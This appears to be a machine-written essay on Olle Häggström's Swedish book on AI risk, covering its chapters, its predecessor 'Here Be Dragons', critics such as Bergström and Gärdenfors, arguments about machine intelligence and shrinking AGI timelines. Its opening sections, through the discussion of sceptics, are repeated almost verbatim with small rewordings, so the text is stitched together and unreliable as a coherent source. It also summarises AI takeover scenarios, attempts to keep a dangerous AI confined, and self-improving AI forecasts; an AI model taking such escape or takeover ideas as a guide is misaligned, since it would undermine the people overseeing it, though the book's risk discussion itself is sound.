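# Olle Häggström's "Tänkande maskiner" (Thinking Machines): its arguments, revisions and Swedish reception

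## The author, the book and its predecessor "Here Be Dragons"

*Tänkande maskiner: Den artificiella intelligensens genombrott* ("Thinking Machines: The Breakthrough of Artificial Intelligence") is a Swedish popular-science book by Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. The Stockholm publisher Fri Tanke published the first edition in spring 2021. A second edition followed in 2023 with a 73-page afterword, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), in which Häggström updates the book and withdraws several of his earlier judgements. His main claim is that advanced AI could do practically unlimited good or wipe out humanity, and that people still have some influence over which happens.

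Häggström wrote the book for general readers. Häggström (2021), in *Häggström hävdar tio år!*, a post on his blog, quotes a reviewer named Fleischer, who found that the book requires no special knowledge of mathematical logic or philosophical ethics, the fields on which its more speculative parts rest. Häggström is the sole author and cites the book under his name alone. Miroslaw Staron refers to "the authors" in *Thinking machines*, a summer reading tip on a University of Gothenburg blog, but the second name there comes from an Amazon listing.

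Häggström came to the subject from pure mathematics. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, in a review that Häggström quotes on his blog, remembers him as a "world famous probabilist" in percolation theory, the study of how connected paths form in a network whose links are randomly open or closed. Häggström started the blog in July 2011, two days after the terrorist attacks in Oslo and on Utøya, partly to stand up for the open society, and wrote about 800 posts in ten years. According to Dubhashi, his polemics over that time moved from religion and rationality to climate change and then to AI.

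### The eleven chapters

Four terms recur throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that has all the abilities underlying human intelligence, each at human level or higher. Superintelligence is AI whose general intelligence exceeds that of humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's chance of a good future. AI alignment is the work of giving AI goals that fit human values well enough for the outcome to be good.

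The chapters run roughly from the present to the far future and back to politics:

1. AI in use today. Häggström begins with algorithms that sort people: who gets a university place, a bank loan or a benefit, and which convicts will probably reoffend. He regards their bias as an old problem in a new medium, since biological neural networks discriminated long before artificial ones did. He also sets apart the "down-to-earth" questions, which arise without any AGI breakthrough.
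2. History, from Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century denial that machines can be creative, and Alan Turing's reply to her, up to the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).
3. "Future AI without AGI": autonomous weapons, and what automation does to jobs.
4. "Timetable for AGI". Häggström's answer in 2021 was anything from a few decades to a century or more.
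5. Scenarios for an AI takeover, among them a 1966 novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* ("The Tale of the Big Computer"), in which an increasingly passive population hands over power of its own accord.
6. The goals that advanced machines might have. The chapter opens with a line from Turing about machines taking control.
7. Alignment, including attempts to keep a dangerous AI shut in a laboratory and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plan for machines that learn human preferences by watching people.
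8. Existential risk. Häggström draws here on the philosopher Toby Ord, who dates the present period of heightened risk from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945.
9. Consciousness. In one passage the philosopher John Searle stands on a hill with a megaphone while machines destroy the world, calling out that everyone should stay calm because machines cannot really want anything.
10. "AI risk denial", on people who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, is one of them.
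11. Policy. Häggström worries about the race between developers. In 2021 he advised readers to accept that development would continue and to try to steer it, advice he revised in the afterword.

Häggström's discussion of autonomous weapons is typical of how he argues. In the opening of chapter 3, which Fri Tanke released as a sample under the title *Framtida AI utan AGI* (2021), he retells a short film from 2017 in which insect-sized drones fly into a lecture hall and kill eleven students. The film was made by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark. Critics called it scaremongering, but Häggström considers it factually sound as a warning. He reasons that an army with 100,000 Kalashnikovs can kill 100,000 times as many enemies as an army with one only if it also has 100,000 soldiers to fire them. Drones that choose their own targets remove that limit.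 Unlike nuclear weapons, they also need no rare or costly raw materials, so the thousands of researchers who signed an open letter in 2015 expected them to reach the black market.

Häggström then turns to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sat with him on a panel at the European Parliament in 2017. Pinker held that only a madman would build a swarm of robot insects to attack individuals, and that a lone madman no longer could, because large collaborations now carry out all significant engineering. Häggström replies that a large collaboration of sane people built the first nuclear weapons in the Manhattan Project. This example shows that we can't rely on teamwork as a safeguard, but not how likely robot insects are to spread to terrorists. The case for that risk rests mostly on how cheap they would be.

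### From many dangers to one

Five years earlier, Häggström had published a much broader book in English. *Here Be Dragons* (Häggström, 2016), published by Oxford University Press, attacks the idea that scientific and technological progress is our salvation and that more of it is always better. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) lists the dangers it covers in his review. Asteroids, pandemics and eruptions that fill the atmosphere with sulphur and block the sunlight would threaten us whatever we did. We would cause others ourselves, such as nuclear war, global warming, engineered pathogens, AI, cheap weapons made with nanotechnology, or conceivably a physics experiment that creates a black hole.

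The book also covers stranger subjects. Häggström discusses mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, and the possibility that employers might one day stop hiring mediocre staff and run thousands of copies of their best worker. He devotes a chapter to whether we are alone in the universe, calls it irresponsible to send messages to extraterrestrials who may not be peaceful, and wonders whether radar astronomy should stop for the same reason. He also writes at length about statistical method. He examines the "doomsday argument", which purports to derive a high probability of imminent extinction from abstract statistical reasoning, and concludes that we can ignore it for now. He ends with a fairly modest request for much more research on such risks. The bibliography has more than 500 entries.

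Most early reviewers liked *Here Be Dragons*. Jonathon Keats in *New Scientist* called it "an essential provocation", and Stephen Cave in the *Financial Times* stressed that Häggström was mapping possible futures without predicting any of them. The probabilist David Aldous gave it five stars on Amazon and compared the style to "a kind of erudite blog". Häggström, who collected these reviews, pointed out that he knew Aldous and the friendly bloggers. The economist Robin Hanson, in a post also titled *Here Be Dragons* on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected to the pages on his own forecasts about uploaded minds, and Häggström conceded that the complaint was partly justified. The harshest verdict came from the sceptics' blog Debunking Denialism, where *Harbingers of Doom* (2017) closed a ten-part review by charging that the book contained many factual errors, on subjects from biological weapons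 to cryonics. Covering so many subjects exposes a book to this kind of criticism, which is one practical argument for limiting the next one to a single subject.

Much of the AI material in *Here Be Dragons* reappears in *Tänkande maskiner*. Both books distinguish final goals from instrumental ones and use the example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Both also discuss the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The discussion took up three pages in 2016 and six in 2021. Häggström (2023) cites Searle again, in *Are large language models intelligent?*, as an example of how people confuse intelligence with consciousness.

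The discussion of sceptics also carried over from "Here Be Dragons", but its tone changed. In 2016 Häggström answered Pinker, Searle, the physicist David Deutsch and the mathematician David Sumpter, granted that good reasons for dismissing the danger might exist, and asked the sceptics to write theirs down properly. In 2021 he called such dismissal "denial", a word he also uses for those who reject climate science, in the heading of the roughly corresponding chapter, which has new targets as well.

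## The author, the book and its predecessor "Here Be Dragons"

*Tänkande maskiner: Den artificiella intelligensens genombrott* ("Thinking Machines: The Breakthrough of Artificial Intelligence") is a Swedish popular-science book by Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. The Stockholm publisher Fri Tanke released the first edition in spring 2021. A second edition followed in 2023 with a 73-page afterword, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), in which Häggström updates the book and withdraws several of his earlier judgements. His main claim is that advanced AI could do practically unlimited good or wipe out humanity, and that people still have some influence over which happens.

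Häggström wrote the book for general readers. Häggström (2021), in *Häggström hävdar tio år!*, a post on his blog, quotes a reviewer named Fleischer, who found that the book requires no special knowledge of mathematical logic or philosophical ethics, the two fields on which its more speculative parts rest. Häggström is the sole author and cites the book under his name alone. Miroslaw Staron refers to "the authors" in *Thinking machines*, a summer reading tip on a University of Gothenburg blog, but the second name in that post comes from an Amazon listing.

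Häggström came to the subject from pure mathematics. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, in a review that Häggström quotes on his blog, remembers him as a "world famous probabilist" in percolation theory, the study of how connected paths form in a network whose links open and close at random. Häggström started the blog in July 2011, two days after the terrorist attacks in Oslo and on Utøya, partly to stand up for the open society, and wrote about 800 posts in ten years. Dubhashi describes how Häggström's polemics moved over that time from religion and rationality to climate change and then to AI.

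### The eleven chapters

Four terms recur throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans in every ability underlying human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI whose general intelligence exceeds that of humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's chance of a good future. AI alignment is the work of giving AI goals that fit human values well enough for the outcome to be good.

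The chapters run roughly from the present to the far future and back to politics:

1. AI in use today. Häggström begins with algorithms that sort people: who gets a university place, a bank loan or a benefit, and which convicts will probably reoffend. He regards their bias as an old problem in a new medium, since biological neural networks discriminated long before artificial ones did. He also sets apart the "down-to-earth" questions, which arise without any AGI breakthrough.
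2. History, from Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century denial that machines can be creative, and Alan Turing's reply to her, up to the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).
3. "Future AI without AGI": autonomous weapons, and what automation does to jobs.
4. "Timetable for AGI". Häggström's answer in 2021 was anything from a few decades to a century or more.
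5. Scenarios for an AI takeover, among them a 1966 novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* ("The Tale of the Big Computer"), in which an increasingly passive population hands over power of its own accord.
6. The goals that advanced machines might have. The chapter opens with a line from Turing about machines taking control.
7. Alignment, including attempts to keep a dangerous AI shut in a laboratory and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plan for machines that learn human preferences by watching people.
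8. Existential risk. Häggström draws here on the philosopher Toby Ord, who dates the present period of heightened risk from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945.
9. Consciousness. In one passage the philosopher John Searle stands on a hill with a megaphone while machines destroy the world, calling out that everyone should stay calm because machines cannot really want anything.
10. "AI risk denial", on people who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, is one of them.
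11. Policy. Häggström worries about the race between developers. In 2021 he advised readers to accept that development would continue and to try to steer it, advice he revised in the afterword.

Häggström's discussion of autonomous weapons is fairly typical of how he argues. In the opening of chapter 3, which Fri Tanke released as a sample under the title *Framtida AI utan AGI* (2021), he retells a short 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads. In the film, insect-sized drones fly into a lecture hall and kill eleven students. Critics called it scaremongering, but Häggström considers it a factually sound warning, partly because drones that choose their own targets don't each need a soldier. An army with 100,000 Kalashnikovs can kill 100,000 times as many enemies as an army with one only if it also has 100,000 soldiers to fire them. Unlike nuclear weapons,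 the drones also need no rare or costly raw materials, so the thousands of researchers who signed an open letter in 2015 expected them to reach the black market.

Häggström then turns to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sat with him on a panel at the European Parliament in 2017. Pinker held that only a madman would build a swarm of robot insects to attack individuals, and that a lone madman could no longer do so because large collaborations now carry out all significant engineering. Häggström replies that the Manhattan Project, a large collaboration with no lone madman in charge, built the first nuclear weapons. The need for teamwork is therefore no safeguard against building dangerous weapons. The argument about how likely robot swarms are to spread to terrorists is separate, and rests mostly on how cheap they would be.

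### From many dangers to one

Five years earlier, Häggström had published a much broader book in English, *Here Be Dragons* (Oxford University Press). In it, Häggström (2016) argues against the idea that scientific and technological progress is our salvation and that more of it is always better. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) lists the book's dangers in his review. Some would threaten us whatever we did, including asteroids, pandemics, and eruptions that fill the atmosphere with sulphur compounds and block the sunlight. We could also create dangers ourselves, such as nuclear war, global warming, engineered pathogens, AI, the cheap weapons that nanotechnology might allow, or conceivably a physics experiment that creates a black hole.

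Some of the book's subjects are stranger. Häggström discusses mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, and suggests that employers might one day stop hiring mediocre staff and instead run masses of copies of their most useful worker. He devotes a chapter to whether we are alone in the universe, calls it irresponsible to send messages to extraterrestrials who may not be peaceful, and wonders whether radar astronomy should stop for the same reason. He also writes at length on statistical method. He examines the "doomsday argument", an attempt to derive a high probability of imminent extinction from abstract statistical reasoning, and concludes that we can ignore it for now. His bibliography has more than 500 entries. In the end he makes a fairly modest request for much more research on such risks.

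The early notices that Häggström collected were mostly warm. Jonathon Keats in *New Scientist* called the book "an essential provocation", and Stephen Cave in the *Financial Times* stressed that Häggström was not predicting any one future. The probabilist David Aldous gave it five stars on Amazon and compared the style to "a kind of erudite blog". Häggström pointed out that he knew Aldous and the bloggers on his list. The economist Robin Hanson was less happy. In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Here Be Dragons*, he responded to the pages on his own forecasts about uploaded minds, and Häggström conceded that his complaint was partly justified. The harshest verdict came from the sceptics' blog Debunking Denialism. Its *Harbingers of Doom* (2017) ended a ten-part review by claiming that the book contained many factual errors. The series covered subjects ranging from biological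 weapons to cryonics and social anxiety.

Much of the AI material in *Here Be Dragons* reappears in *Tänkande maskiner*. Both books distinguish final from instrumental goals and use the example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Both also discuss the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. That discussion grew from three pages in 2016 to six in 2021. *Are large language models intelligent?* (Häggström, 2023) again cites Searle, as an example of how people confuse intelligence with consciousness.

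The discussion of the sceptics also carried over to the new book, but its tone changed. In 2016 Häggström answered Pinker, Searle, the physicist David Deutsch and the mathematician David Sumpter. He granted that there might be good reasons for dismissing the danger, and asked the doubters to write theirs down properly. In a chapter heading in 2021, he called such dismissal "denial", a word he also uses for the rejection of climate science. That label is hard to reconcile with his remark, in a blog exchange in October 2016, that the theory behind the paperclip scenario could be wrong.

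None of the eleven chapters is about asteroids, nanotechnology or extraterrestrials, which *Here Be Dragons* covered. *Tänkande maskiner* uses the space for bias, jobs, weapons, timetables and policy, and for work that did not exist in 2016, such as the GPT models and Russell's 2019 book on alignment. The narrower focus also reflects a change in how Häggström ranks the dangers. In a lecture in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) said that in recent years he had come to see AI as the largest and most urgent of humanity's fateful questions, ahead of climate change.

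### Why extinction counts for so much

A ranking like that depends on how much worse extinction is than other catastrophes. In 2016 Häggström addressed this question using the British philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first kills 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, so the two look almost equally bad. Parfit thought the difference between them was far greater than the difference between the first disaster and no disaster, because the last 80 million people are the possible ancestors of everyone who would live later. As an illustration, if humanity could go on for another million years with eight billion births a century, extinction would prevent 80 trillion lives. The argument assumes that the survivors would recover, and that it counts as a loss when people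 who could have existed never do.

It also assumes that welfare in the distant future counts about as much as welfare now. Economists often discount the future. At a yearly rate *r*, welfare *t* years ahead has only 1/(1+*r*)^*t* of the weight it would have today. Even at one per cent, Parfit's trillions count for almost nothing, because welfare a century away keeps 37 per cent of its weight and welfare a thousand years away about one part in 21,000. At that rate, an endless future of constant welfare is worth only 100 years of welfare at the present level.

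Häggström opposes discounting of this kind, but he also sees a problem with rejecting it. Almost any sacrifice today that brings a lasting gain would then seem worth making, until the living have almost nothing left. Bergström thinks Häggström wavers on this, and on whether Parfit's comparison obliges us to spend nearly all our resources on preventing extinction. Bergström has some sympathy, because he suspects the problem has no solution. He compares it to the question of how much the rich should give to people who are poor today.

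Bergström's main objection is that Häggström wants research money for the survival of humanity but nowhere in the 2016 book argues that survival is valuable. Nor can Häggström easily appeal to a moral fact, because he does not believe in objective moral truths and accepts Hume's law, the principle that statements about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. Evolution may explain why most people want humanity to continue, but that doesn't make its survival good. Bergström drily suggests that perhaps we should vote on it. He adds that the value of survival must depend on how the survivors live, and that lives of war, disease and poverty might be worse than none. He also says that someone who cares only about happiness ought to be delighted if conscious robots much happier than we are replaced us.

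Häggström responded to the review on his blog on 13 April 2016. The replies that Bergström records concern the Chinese room and whether the experts who dismiss an intelligence explosion have seriously considered it. Bergström records no reply on the value of survival, but the definition of existential risk given above provides part of one. It includes the permanent loss of a good future, so a long future of misery would also count as a catastrophe. In the 2023 afterword, Häggström also says he hopes for a future that is both long and flourishing. The case of the happy robots is harder for him to answer than for most people, because he takes machine consciousness seriously as a possibility and so cannot simply assume that the robots feel nothing. He would need to say that something besides welfare matters, or that an AI which destroys us will probably not be happy.

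If dangerous AI is only decades away, this matters less for *Tänkande maskiner* than it did in 2016, because the victims would include people alive today, whose deaths are bad on nearly any moral view. Even with a discount rate of one per cent a year, deaths 30 years from now keep 74 per cent of their weight. That is enough to support the call for caution. The claim that AI outranks every other danger is easier to challenge, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could also kill billions, and only Parfit's argument about the people who would come later sets extinction apart from those.

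## Whether machines can be intelligent, and when

Häggström's call for caution depends on machines becoming capable enough to threaten us, and on that happening fairly soon. In the first edition he discussed both conditions in terms of AGI, which has to match humans in every mental ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for a limited kind of cognitive task, such as board games or image recognition. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors disagrees with Häggström about nearly everything, but he likes this definition of AGI because it comes with a checkable list of abilities, including memory, logic, mathematics, spatial visualisation, planning, creativity and social manipulation. In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) prefers it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's talk of systems "far smarter" than a human mind, which he finds almost circular.

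### Trouble with AGI as a milestone

Within months of publishing the book, Häggström was criticising the concept of common sense. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, a blog post from July 2021, Häggström (2021) responded to people who point to a silly mistake by an AI system and conclude that dangerous machines must be far off. In one such mistake, a camera system that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match followed a linesman's bald head instead. People call this a lack of common sense, but Häggström thinks the phrase is mostly a label for whatever humans still do better. By the same standard, the way humans play chess would show that they lack common sense. If he is right, critics will find failures of common sense until the day someone builds AGI, and the existence of such failures is no evidence that the day is distant.

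He added that AI might not need common sense to be dangerous. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a maze to marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, as every human player quickly learns. Researchers had built a program that solved Sokoban puzzles at a superhuman level, apparently without learning this. Häggström wrote that nobody had given a clear argument for why taking over the world should be different. But one fairly obvious argument is that Sokoban has a few fixed rules, so a program can try huge numbers of moves and discard the failures without consequence. Nobody can rehearse a takeover of the world like that, and a basic gap in understanding would matter much more.

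In the afterword to Fri Tanke's 2023 edition, Häggström makes two complaints about the concept of AGI. First, because the definition requires every human ability, it tempts people to treat a single weakness as proof that AI is harmless. Second, GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was neither narrow nor general. It had too many gaps to count as AGI, but it was good at so many things that Häggström thought calling it narrow would be an insult. He now asks when AI will be better than us at enough of the abilities that matter for taking power. Language and the ability to develop AI probably matter a great deal, and tracking a football hardly at all. In his 2025 lecture in Lund, Häggström said he didn't think AI would have to learn to tie a shoelace first.

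He therefore moved to "transformative AI", a term he took from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, for AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition allows for silly mistakes, since a system could transform the economy and still be bad at filming football. But AI could also change the world as much as the steam engine did while leaving people in charge, so the term doesn't quite capture the moment that worries him. His July 2021 post mentions a better fit, Andrew Critch and David Krueger's "prepotent AI", which is at least as transformative as humanity itself and which humans cannot stop.

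### A test for arguments against machine intelligence

Some sceptics hold that language models have no intelligence at all. In the afterword, Häggström considers seven arguments for this view and asks whether each could, with small changes, be used to show that humans have no intelligence. If it could, the argument must contain a mistake, because humans plainly have some. He wrote on his blog in April 2023 that he had yet to see a principled argument that ruled out intelligence in language models without also ruling it out in people.

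The crudest version of the common-sense argument fails at once, since everyone has said something stupid. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas filled a 50-page report, *GPT-4 can't reason*, with the model's blunders. GPT-4 gave 1405 × 1421 as 1,996,025 when the answer is 1,996,505. It also failed to work out that a woman was alive at noon when someone had measured her blood pressure at seven that evening. Arkoudas wrote that he would deny the ability to reason to a human who made these mistakes. Häggström objects that Arkoudas picked tasks that are mostly easy for us and hard for GPT-4, and that one could just as well compile the opposite list. (Few people could do that multiplication in their heads.)

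For positive evidence, Häggström asks readers to imagine that they doubt his intelligence and set him a puzzle. Michael is at the famous museum in France, looking at its best-known painting, but the artist only reminds him of his favourite childhood cartoon character. Which country does the thing in the character's hand come from? The museum is the Louvre, and the painting is the *Mona Lisa* by Leonardo da Vinci, who shares his first name with one of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. That turtle carries a katana, a sword that comes from Japan.

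This answer came from PaLM, a Google language model, in spring 2022, though anyone who heard Häggström reason this way would agree that he was thinking. It makes the small mistake of giving the turtle the surname da Vinci. The English original also includes an irrelevant remark that Leonardo da Vinci is from Italy, which Häggström left out of his Swedish translation. Neither flaw undermines the reasoning. Häggström concludes that anyone who would call him intelligent for this answer must say the same of PaLM or be guilty of discrimination.

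That is a little hasty, because it matters how a system arrives at its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had written in advance a good reply to anything a judge might ask. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), philosophers generally agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. We also know more about how people arrive at their answers than about how PaLM did. PaLM does not work like Blockhead, however. Even *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), which denies that language models have minds, distinguishes them from a table of stored replies. A later example makes mere recall even less likely. Researchers at Microsoft asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, so that it could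 not simply repeat a textbook, and it produced a recognisable version of Euclid's proof.

### Four of the arguments

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI is only mathematics and so could never develop a mind of its own. Häggström agrees that no single multiplication is intelligent, but points out that no single atom in a brain is either. In Lund he called the mistake *reductio ad reductem* and applied it to Einstein, whose brain consisted entirely of stupid particles. The popular version, that a language model is "just matrix multiplication", is also inaccurate. If one layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *A*, and the next multiplies the result by *B*, then *B*(*Ax*) is the same as a single multiplication by the matrix *BA*. A hundred such layers could do no more than one. Networks avoid this because each layer also contains a nonlinear function. Häggström's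 comparison with the brain works very well against Andreessen's argument, but it shows only that simple parts don't rule intelligence out, since a windmill has unintelligent parts too and isn't intelligent.

Another argument is that language models only predict the next word. Häggström replies that this confuses what developers train a model to do with what it then does. Evolution "trained" humans to leave fertile offspring, yet people use contraceptives, and it would be absurd to dismiss a driving instructor's advice about seat belts as an attempt to reproduce. He names the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a distinguished researcher who makes this mistake, and admits that he could have made it himself a couple of years earlier. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) mainly urges people to remember how the systems work and to be careful with words such as "knows" and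 "believes". That advice still seems sound. Evolution shows that a system can end up with aims other than the one that shaped it, but it doesn't show that language models have done so, and Häggström himself says we know very little about what drives have emerged in them. A simpler reply is that predicting the next word can be hard. To predict that the answer to the Louvre puzzle is "Japan", a system must somehow connect the museum to the sword.

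The third argument is that words mean nothing to a language model because it has never had contact with the objects they stand for. It can write about chairs without having seen or sat on one. Häggström answers, following Immanuel Kant, that humans have no direct contact with chairs either and instead receive light, sound and nerve signals, much as GPT-4 receives text. He adds that he can think about the Big Bang, unicorns and the number 42 without having met any of them.

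The test works least well here. The sceptic can drop the claim that humans have direct access to things and argue only that we can act on a chair, see what happens and correct our beliefs, while a model trained only on text has to rely on what other people wrote. This version of the argument doesn't apply to humans, so it passes Häggström's test. It is also much weaker, because it concerns only systems that can't sense or act, and developers can add both abilities.

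The last of the four arguments is that language models lack intelligence because they lack consciousness. Häggström replies that he is certain only of his own consciousness, so the argument would oblige him to doubt everyone else's intelligence. But he also calls it highly plausible that other people are conscious, since their brains resemble his, and a sceptic could say that this reasoning gives less support to machine consciousness. His better reply is that intelligence concerns what someone can do, while consciousness concerns what it is like, if anything, to be them. Nobody has shown that intelligence requires consciousness, and if it did, intelligent behaviour by machines would itself be evidence that they were conscious.

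If an argument would also show that humans are unintelligent, something in it is wrong, but its conclusion could still be true. For example, "Whales live in the sea, so they are not fish" is a terrible argument, because herring live in the sea and are fish, but its conclusion is correct. To show that a language model is intelligent, we need evidence of what it can do, like the Louvre puzzle and harder tests. Häggström also overreaches when he writes that all seven arguments depend in the end on something almost supernatural in human thinking, since the ability to pick up a chair is not supernatural.

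Häggström still uses the method in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), where he responds to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She dismisses forecasts of self-improving AI because nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build something smarter than us. Häggström objects that, by that standard, nobody could reasonably expect any technology before someone had already worked out how to build it. His objection defends the possibility of self-improving AI, but a forecast for 2030 needs separate evidence.

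### The Chinese room and the chess grandmaster

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attempt to show that running a program is never enough for a mind. Lorentzon (1991), in *Intentionala maskiner*, explains that Searle wanted to show that computers differ from minds in principle, because a computer lacks the built-in "aboutness" of real thoughts however complex its program is. A common reply is that the man in the room, who follows a rulebook, is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

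Häggström suggested in 2016 that the man's body might then house two minds, one of which knows Chinese. Bergström (2016) found this unreasonable. He argued that he could "play" chess at grandmaster level if a grandmaster told him what to play, but nobody would say that he had a split personality, with one half brilliant at chess. He would be a bad player following orders. Bergström thinks that the real understanding behind a program belongs to whoever designed it.

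The comparison is vivid, but it includes a grandmaster who really can play chess, so it fits a program built on experts' knowledge better than it fits AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any human, including its designers, so its skill must lie outside them. The comparison doesn't help us decide whether such a skill amounts to understanding.

Bergström and Häggström continued the argument for years. Bergström later argued that the supposed Chinese-speaking mind could not even read the rulebook, which is in English. In January 2022 Häggström replied that he understands Swedish without knowing the firing thresholds of his neurons. He added that he wasn't convinced the Chinese-speaking mind would be conscious, and that the scenario was so unrealistic that the question probably had no answer. He needed only the possibility that it would be conscious,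 because Searle's argument has to rule that out.

Searle also thought his argument made a machine uprising impossible. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström disputes this with good reason. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so even if he is right about understanding, he gives no reason to expect machines to perform badly.

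### Problems outside the training data

Gärdenfors makes a different kind of objection, about performance. He uses the psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as the ability to consciously adapt one's thinking to new requirements. Humans and animals respond at once to new situations, though not always well, but he says AI systems cannot handle cases outside their training domain. Unlike most of the arguments on Häggström's list, this one doesn't obviously apply to humans too.

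Gärdenfors takes much of his support from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. A system is ergodic, roughly, if data collected for long enough become representative of how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith hold that computers can model only ergodic systems and that most natural systems, including the brain, are not ergodic. Gärdenfors thinks they are probably right about nature but concedes that they cannot prove it. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, written after ChatGPT appeared, Smith stands by the conclusion that AGI is mathematically impossible.

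Häggström's test is of some use here, because people can't predict non-ergodic systems exactly either. They get by with rough models and corrections, and a machine might do the same. Building something intelligent also doesn't require modelling a brain, just as building an aircraft doesn't require modelling a bird.

The strength of the claim about new situations depends on what counts as outside the training. Probably nobody had asked PaLM about Michael and his turtle before, yet it combined facts from its training into a new answer. Gärdenfors could reply that museums, painters and cartoons were all in the training data and that only the combination was new. But much of what people call a new situation is also a new combination of familiar things. To separate machines from people, he needs to identify a kind of novelty that only people can handle.

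In Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, Gärdenfors says that even two-year-olds can think in terms of cause and effect and AI can't. Researchers can at least test this by putting a system into an unfamiliar game and watching whether it works out what its own actions cause. The Sokoban program is evidence both for and against this claim. It was better than people at finding sequences of moves that led to the goal, but apparently never understood what happens to a box in a corner. Gärdenfors could reasonably say that AI is weaker in unfamiliar situations, but his argument doesn't show that it cannot think in terms of cause and effect.

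### A shrinking timetable

In 2021, Häggström's range was wide, from a few decades to a century or more, but he thought it unwise to dismiss the staff of OpenAI, whose median answer in an internal 2020 poll was 15 years. By September 2023 he thought the decisive turning point could well come in the 2020s, though obstacles might delay it to the 2030s, the 2040s or later. He says in his English-language newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that his estimates had been shrinking since about 2019. In early 2023 he got to know Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and began to take seriously the idea that only years remained.

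Häggström noticed that people seemed to expect the breakthrough sooner the closer they were to Silicon Valley, but he didn't want to rely on the mood there. He looked instead for written arguments, and relied most on those of two researchers at Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 report, Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when developers could afford it. She spread her probabilities over the rest of the century, with a median of 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to 2040, because models had kept improving as they grew, with no sign of a ceiling, and because she had neglected how success attracts money for still larger ones. In May 2023 she suggested that the wait could be a few years, or 15 years or more, depending on whether bigger language models learned to split large problems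 into parts and solve them in turn.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report models these feedback loops in more detail. Better AI attracts investment, which pays for further improvements. It can also do part of the research, and a company can run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher. Häggström thought the resulting acceleration could be dramatic. He acknowledged that two close colleagues might share the same blind spots.

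Whether feedback leads to an explosion depends on whether it keeps getting stronger. If one generation of AI takes a year to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the development times in years are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their total stays below two years however many generations we add. If the halving happens only once, every later generation takes six months, so progress is faster but steady. Human work can also be a bottleneck. If people must still do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly, so leaving half the work to people limits research to twice its old speed.

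### Evidence since the afterword

In his Lund lecture Häggström relied on a March 2025 study by METR, an AI safety organisation. METR measured software tasks by the time a human expert needs for them, and found that the length of tasks AI could manage had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average. If the trend continued, AI would manage tasks that take an expert a 40-hour working week after a little more than five doublings, or about three years, in the spring of 2028. Häggström thought the pace had if anything picked up since 2024, but warned that extending the trend involves large uncertainties.

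He also praised *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario they consider most likely, AI matches the best human AI developers in 2027. The leading companies then put hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work, and superintelligence follows within months. This is Davidson's feedback in its strongest form, and it requires that human work soon stops being a bottleneck. METR's trend can't show whether that will happen, because research involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing software.

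In 2023 Häggström thought that AI might already have begun to speed up AI research on a small scale, because language models had become good at writing code. The question was still open three years later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses it under the heading "AI starts to build itself… maybe".

The episode's other evidence from 2026 is mixed. It reports that AI revenue soared, which fits the part of Davidson's model in which success attracts investment, and that OpenAI made a mathematical breakthrough. But it also reports that capabilities jumped and then flattened out and that AI still has trouble running a business, and it gives four reasons why the wait could still be long.

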